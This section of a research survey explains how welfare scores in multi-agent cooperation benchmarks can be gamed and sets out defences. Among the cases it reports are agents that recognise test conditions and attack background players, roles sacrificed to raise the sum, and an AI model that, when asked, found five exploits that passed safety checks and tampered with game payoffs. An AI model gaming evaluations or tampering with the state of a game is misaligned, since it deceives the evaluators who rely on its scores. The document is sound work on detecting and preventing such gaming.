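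A team can also have a good average despite very uneven results. The top two teams in the Melting Pot contest excelled in a few substrates and did very badly in others. Scores could exceed 1, so a team with 2.0 and 0.3 in two substrates would have a higher average than a team with 1.1 in both. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams within each substrate. Smith and colleagues rescaled scores by the theoretical minimum and maximum of each scenario, but based their main ranking on Elo ratings, a system from chess, because randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare. They also tried three voting-based methods, and the same three agents ranked highest each time.

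## How each score can be gamed

Gaming a score means raising it without improving what the designer wants to measure, as teams did in the Melting Pot contest by exploiting background agents. Whether a strategy counts as gaming depends on the benchmark's purpose. If a team makes one member do all the cleaning, its score is valid for a designer who only wants to know how many apples a group can grow, but misleading for one who wants to know whether agents can cooperate to everyone's benefit.

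Three kinds of actor can game a score:

- Agents can learn to do it when developers train them on the score, even if nobody intends it.
- Developers choose which agents to submit, how many attempts to make and which results to report.
- Designers set the payoffs, roles and baselines, so they can make a benchmark flatter a favoured method.

Researchers have caught agents using some of these attacks. Others follow from the formulas alone, with no documented case.

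### Sacrificing a role to raise the sum

The sum goes up whenever one agent's loss is smaller than the others' gain. Suppose three delivery robots share 30 batteries, and the first earns 2 points per battery while the others earn 1. With equal shares, the payoffs are (20, 10, 10), for a total of 40. If the first robot gets every battery, they are (60, 0, 0), and the total is 60. Likewise, if an unpleasant job takes 5 points from one robot and gives the other two 3 points each, the total rises by 1 every time that robot does it.

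The total payoff can rise while the worst-off player ends up with less, as Gallego observed in the Clean Up experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 guided a second model that wrote programs for ten players, who lost 1 point each time they used the cleaning beam. When the objective was the sum of payoffs and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, the total rose from about 1,930 points per episode to 3,200, an average of 320 per player, but the worst-off player's payoff fell from −159 to −211. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the programs, the total rose from 860 to 3,120 and the lowest payoff fell from −151 to −196.

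Opus's instructions for the two objectives differed only in the setting that named the score. In all four runs on the minimum, it told the programmer to share the cleaning, usually by having players take turns. In all four runs on the sum, it instead assigned some players to clean permanently. With those players sacrificed, the total was only about 1% higher than in the runs on the minimum with Gemini, but 21% higher with Sonnet.

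Fixed roles don't always raise the sum. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on their mean reward in Clean Up, and all ten pairs in each of two settings ended up with one cleaner and one free rider. Selfish agents did the same. In the harder setting, where the cleaning beam often failed, the pairs trained on mean reward earned about 180 points per episode. Agents whose objective included both each other's rewards and equality usually shared the cleaning and earned about 310. So the fixed roles there look more like a failure to learn than like gaming.

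The sum can also rise without the agents getting more of the intended work done. Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a factory in which five agents each make a different part, and a finished product needs one of each. Agents earned their reward mainly for making parts. Those trained on the average reward finished only 9 products, although one of them made 71 parts. Selfish agents finished 19 products. Jiang and Lu don't report the total number of parts, so it's unclear whether the agents trained on the average reward raised the sum by making more parts.

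### Neglect, low baselines and threats

A team that maximises its minimum payoff has no reason to help any agent above that minimum. It scores 10 for both (10, 10, 10) and (10, 40, 40), and it would give up the second for (10.1, 10.1, 10.1), losing almost 60 points of total payoff to raise its score by 0.1.

This attack has only been derived, not observed. Jiang and Lu's results are not an example of it, even though their agents trained on the minimum wasted a great deal. In one game, four agents shared a machine that only one could use at a time. Selfish agents kept it busy 96% of the time, compared with 47% for agents trained on the minimum. In another game, ten agents chased targets and grew faster with each one they ate. The agents trained on the minimum ate 18 targets in total, compared with 791 for selfish agents and 84 for agents that moved at random. The worst-off agent trained on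 the minimum ate nothing, so the group also failed on its own score. Jiang and Lu attribute the poor results to the minimum being nearly always close to zero, which gave the agents almost nothing to learn from.

Aiming to raise the minimum can even raise the total. When Gallego used Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model, to write the Clean Up programs, the total was 1,710 points in the run that aimed for the minimum and 870 in the run that aimed for the sum. Gallego's explanation is that protecting the worst-off player forced the programs to coordinate. This is plausible, though there was only one run of each.

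The Nash product depends on gains over the disagreement points, so a team can raise its score by lowering those points. Suppose a benchmark measures them by having the agents play without communicating, and the members of team D could earn 5 each that way. Their gains are then 5 each and the product is 125. If they deliberately earn nothing in the baseline runs, their gains are 10 each and the product is 1,000, although they cooperate no better than before. This also doubles Kalai's score, the lowest gain, from 5 to 10. Developers could also argue for disagreement points that favor their own team, since a point slightly above 3 in role 1 is enough to put team A ahead of team C.

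An agent that bargains by Nash's rule can gain by damaging its partner's alternatives. When two agents divide 100 points and would get 40 and 10 without a deal, the rule gives them 65 and 35. If the first agent reduces its partner's 10 to zero, the division becomes 70 and 30.

A single agent can also threaten to reduce the product to zero by giving up its own gain. If team C's poorest member stops working and the others carry on as before, the payoffs are (0, 14, 16). The sum falls from 37 to 30 and the Gini-adjusted score from 10.33 to 6.44, but the product falls from 1,568 to zero. Suppose the agent threatens this unless the payoffs change to (20, 4, 4). Partners trained to maximise the product should accept, because 320 is more than zero. Partners trained on the minimum would also accept. Partners trained on the sum should refuse, because the new total of 28 is less than the 30 available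 without the agent's help. All these attacks on the Nash product are derived. The threat works only if the agent making it has a different objective from its partners.

### Destroying surplus to look equal

A team can get a perfect score on equality (1 − G) or on payoff gaps by destroying the extra points its richer members hold. This is the levelling-down objection in practice. Team A's equality would rise from 0.54 to 1 if it threw away 39 of its 48 points and ended with (3, 3, 3). Gallego's results include a more extreme case. Before Opus changed anything, the programs Gemma wrote made all ten players fire the cleaning beam constantly and collect no apples. Every player lost 1,000 points, and the equality score was 1.00. Nobody was gaming the score, but ranking teams by equality would have put this one at the top.

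Hughes and colleagues observed agents destroying surplus on purpose. In a small test game, two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed its neighbour's uncollected apples, but it gained no apples by doing so. Agents penalised in training for falling behind pressed the button, while selfish agents did not.

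Suppose the richer agent would have collected 20 apples and the poorer one 10, but the button stops the richer one at 10. Equality rises from 0.83 to 1. With a weight of 5 on being behind, which worked best in Hughes and colleagues' main experiments, the poorer agent's utility rises from 10 − 5 × 10 = −40 to 10. The Gini-adjusted score falls from 12.5 to 10, so agents trained as a team to maximize this score would have had no reason to press the button.

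Taking points from any agent without giving them to another always lowers the Gini-adjusted score. The score is an average of the payoffs weighted by rank, and with n agents even the richest has a positive weight, $1/n^2$. When the payoffs are sorted again after the loss, no position in the list has a higher payoff than before and at least one has a lower payoff, so the weighted average falls. For example, taking 9 points from team A's richest member lowers the score from 8.67 to 7.67.

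The Gini-adjusted score can reward wasteful transfers. With three agents, a point for the poorest counts five times as much as a point for the richest. If team A's richest member loses 4 points and the poorest receives only 1 of them, the team ends up with (32, 9, 4) and its score rises to 8.78. In a group of 100, the poorest agent's weight is 199 times the richest's, so a team could raise its score by destroying well over a hundred points to deliver one. The AI Economist's version of the score gives the richest agent no weight, so destroying that agent's lead doesn't lower the score.

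Holding back sometimes does little or no harm. Jiang and Lu trained agents on a reward that rises with the group's average and falls as an agent's own payoff moves away from that average in either direction. In the game with targets, agents that were ahead tended to avoid the targets. The others ate them instead, and the total was 830, slightly more than the selfish agents' 791. With the shared machine, usage fell only from 96% to 90%.

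Language models also sometimes give up points to hurt a rival, but this is weaker evidence of levelling down. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all since superseded, to divide points between themselves and a peer. One menu offered (5, 7), (4, 1), (2, −2) and (−1, −6), with the model's own points first. Some of the models sacrificed points to reduce a peer's advantage. Moving from (5, 7) to (4, 1) lowers the model's payoff by 1 point and the peer's by 6, but it widens the gap, because the model goes from 2 points behind to 3 points ahead. This choice seems aimed at getting ahead, and a measure that penalises payoff gaps would give the pair a worse score for it.

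### Exploiting other agents' fairness

Agents can also exploit rules or partners that promote fairness. Zheng and colleagues saw this in the AI Economist, where some tax rates were lower on high incomes. The most skilled agent learned to alternate between high and low earnings instead of earning a steady amount, which reduced what it paid towards everyone else's share. For example, if the tax is 40% on the first 10 coins in a period and 20% on the rest, an agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 8 in total, while one that earns 20 and then nothing pays 6. The planner that set the taxes still beat the other tax systems on its own objective.

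Fair-minded agents can be easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues describe their "guilty" agents, which dislike being ahead, as quite exploitable, because these agents sustained cooperation only when most or all of the group shared that dislike. A benchmark that tests such agents only with each other would miss this weakness.

### Choosing the standard, the group or the scale

Scoring each team by whichever welfare function gives it the highest score encourages agents to meet the easiest standard. If the sum is an accepted function, the players in CoopEval's Trust Game get a perfect score for (0, 20), where the second player keeps everything. If equality is accepted, team E also gets a perfect score, though each member has only 1 point. These cases are derived. The remedy is to accept only functions that are defensible on their own.

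Changing who is in the group can affect any of the scores. Forty-eight agents that earn 1 point each have the same total as team A, so sums are comparable only between groups of equal size. Leaving out the poorest agent can raise the other scores. Without its third member, team A has payoffs of (36, 9). Its minimum rises from 3 to 9, its root Nash welfare from 9.9 to 18 and its Gini-adjusted score from 8.67 to 15.75. A developer could get this increase by discarding agents that crashed or were eliminated.

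The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained raised their total by shooting each other into time-outs. All twelve agents still counted toward the score, including those in time-out, so the total rose because the group collected more apples. A designer has to decide whether the benchmark should reward cooperation by force.

A designer who wanted agents to look fair could also give them identical roles and an open map. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, groups of four language-model agents shared a common pool. With identical roles, all six models had equality scores between 0.978 and 1. Adding a dominant agent lowered equality by an average of 4.1%, 10.2% or 20.5%, depending on the version of the game. In the harshest version, equality fell by 44.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only 4.2% for o3, a difference that did not appear when roles were identical. Perolat and colleagues found more inequality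 on maps where walls let agents keep others out.

A benchmark designer can also change the ranking by choosing the minimum and maximum used to rescale payoffs. Suppose Team A earns 10 points in the first game and 2 in the second, while Team B earns 6 and 5. If both games are scaled from 0 to 10, Team A leads with a total of 1.2 to 1.1. If the designer sets the maximum for the second game to 5, Team B leads 1.6 to 1.4.

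Developers who choose a metric after seeing the results have even more freedom, since teams A, B, C and D each win on one of the standard scores. They can also report only the best of many training runs. If ten runs are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true average.

Gallego's search kept any change that raised the score, so luck could have inflated the results. To check, Gallego averaged over all the programs written at each step instead of only the selected ones. In runs scored on the sum, this average was about 2,500 to 3,000, compared with 3,100 to 3,200 for the selected programs, so most of the improvement was real.

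### Recognising the test and tampering with it

An agent can game a score by behaving well only in situations that it recognises as affecting the score. The winning entry in the Melting Pot contest did something close to this. It used a fixed opening sequence to tell its own copies from background players, and then attacked the background players.

A more direct attack is to change the payoffs. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the programs that controlled the players had access to the running game. Gallego found no sign of cheating in the ordinary experiments. But when asked to look for exploits, Claude Opus 4.6 found five that passed the automatic safety checks. They raised one player's reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measured social metrics. No welfare function can protect against this, because every welfare function is calculated from the reported payoffs.

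### Which defences work

| Attack | Evidence | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing a role to raise the sum | Observed | A floor on the lowest payoff |
| Neglecting everyone above the minimum | Derived | Published payoff profiles |
| Doing badly in baseline runs | Derived | Baselines calculated from the rules |
| Threatening to ruin the group's score | Derived | An exploitability test |
| Destroying surplus to reduce gaps | Observed | A score that passes the Pareto test |
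| Meeting the easiest of several standards | Derived | A floor, and fewer accepted standards |
| Leaving out poor or eliminated agents | Derived | A fixed list of agents, with every payoff published |
| Choosing the metric or scale afterwards | Derived | Scores and scales fixed in advance |
| Recognising background players | Observed | Hidden co-players, tested with one focal agent at a time |
| Tampering with the game | Observed when researchers asked for it | Agents that can't alter the game's state |

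With a floor, a team's sum counts only if every member reaches a set payoff. A natural choice for the floor is what each agent could get without cooperating. The outcome (0, 20) in the Trust Game would then fail, because the investor could have had 4. The programs that Gallego optimised for the sum would fail any floor of zero or higher. The level of the floor can change which team wins. Among the imaginary teams, A wins with a floor of 3 or lower, C with one above 3 and up to 7, and D with one above 7 and up to 10. Agents trained with a floor may also learn to give the worst-off member only that amount.

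Rotating roles prevents developers from reserving the best role for their strongest agent, but it can hide low payoffs in some roles. If Gallego had shuffled the players' numbers before every episode, the programs with permanent cleaners would have given each player about 320 points on average, so their minimum would have exceeded the 290 of the programs that shared the work. Designers who rotate roles should therefore also report the lowest average payoff of any role.

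Hidden co-players make it harder to prepare for particular opponents, but they didn't prevent gaming in the Melting Pot contest. Although the final used new scenarios, the winning entry treated any player that didn't know its opening sequence as a background player. Testing one focal agent at a time would make such a signal useless. Including the background players' payoffs in the score would also reduce the incentive to attack them.

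An exploitability test, such as the one in Welfare Diplomacy, catches groups that do well only because nobody tries to take advantage of them. It would probably expose both the guilty agents and partners that give in to threats. It wouldn't reveal a sacrificed role, since a group can mistreat one of its members and still be safe from outsiders.

Publishing payoff profiles lets readers find sacrificed roles and destroyed surplus, though it doesn't prevent gaming. The profiles need to include eliminated agents, background players and any baseline runs. Deliberately poor play in a baseline run can still be hard to distinguish from a lack of skill, so it's safer to calculate the baseline from the game's rules where possible.

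Fixing the score in advance stops developers and designers from choosing a convenient metric, floor, scale or disagreement point later, but it also lets developers know exactly what to train for. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego fixed each objective beforehand and did not let Opus change the game or the evaluation. An inspection of the final prompts and code from all 12 main runs found no hard-coded actions and no tuning to particular test episodes. These precautions seem to have prevented cheating, but they couldn't stop the programs from sacrificing the cleaners, because that was a legitimate way to raise the sum.
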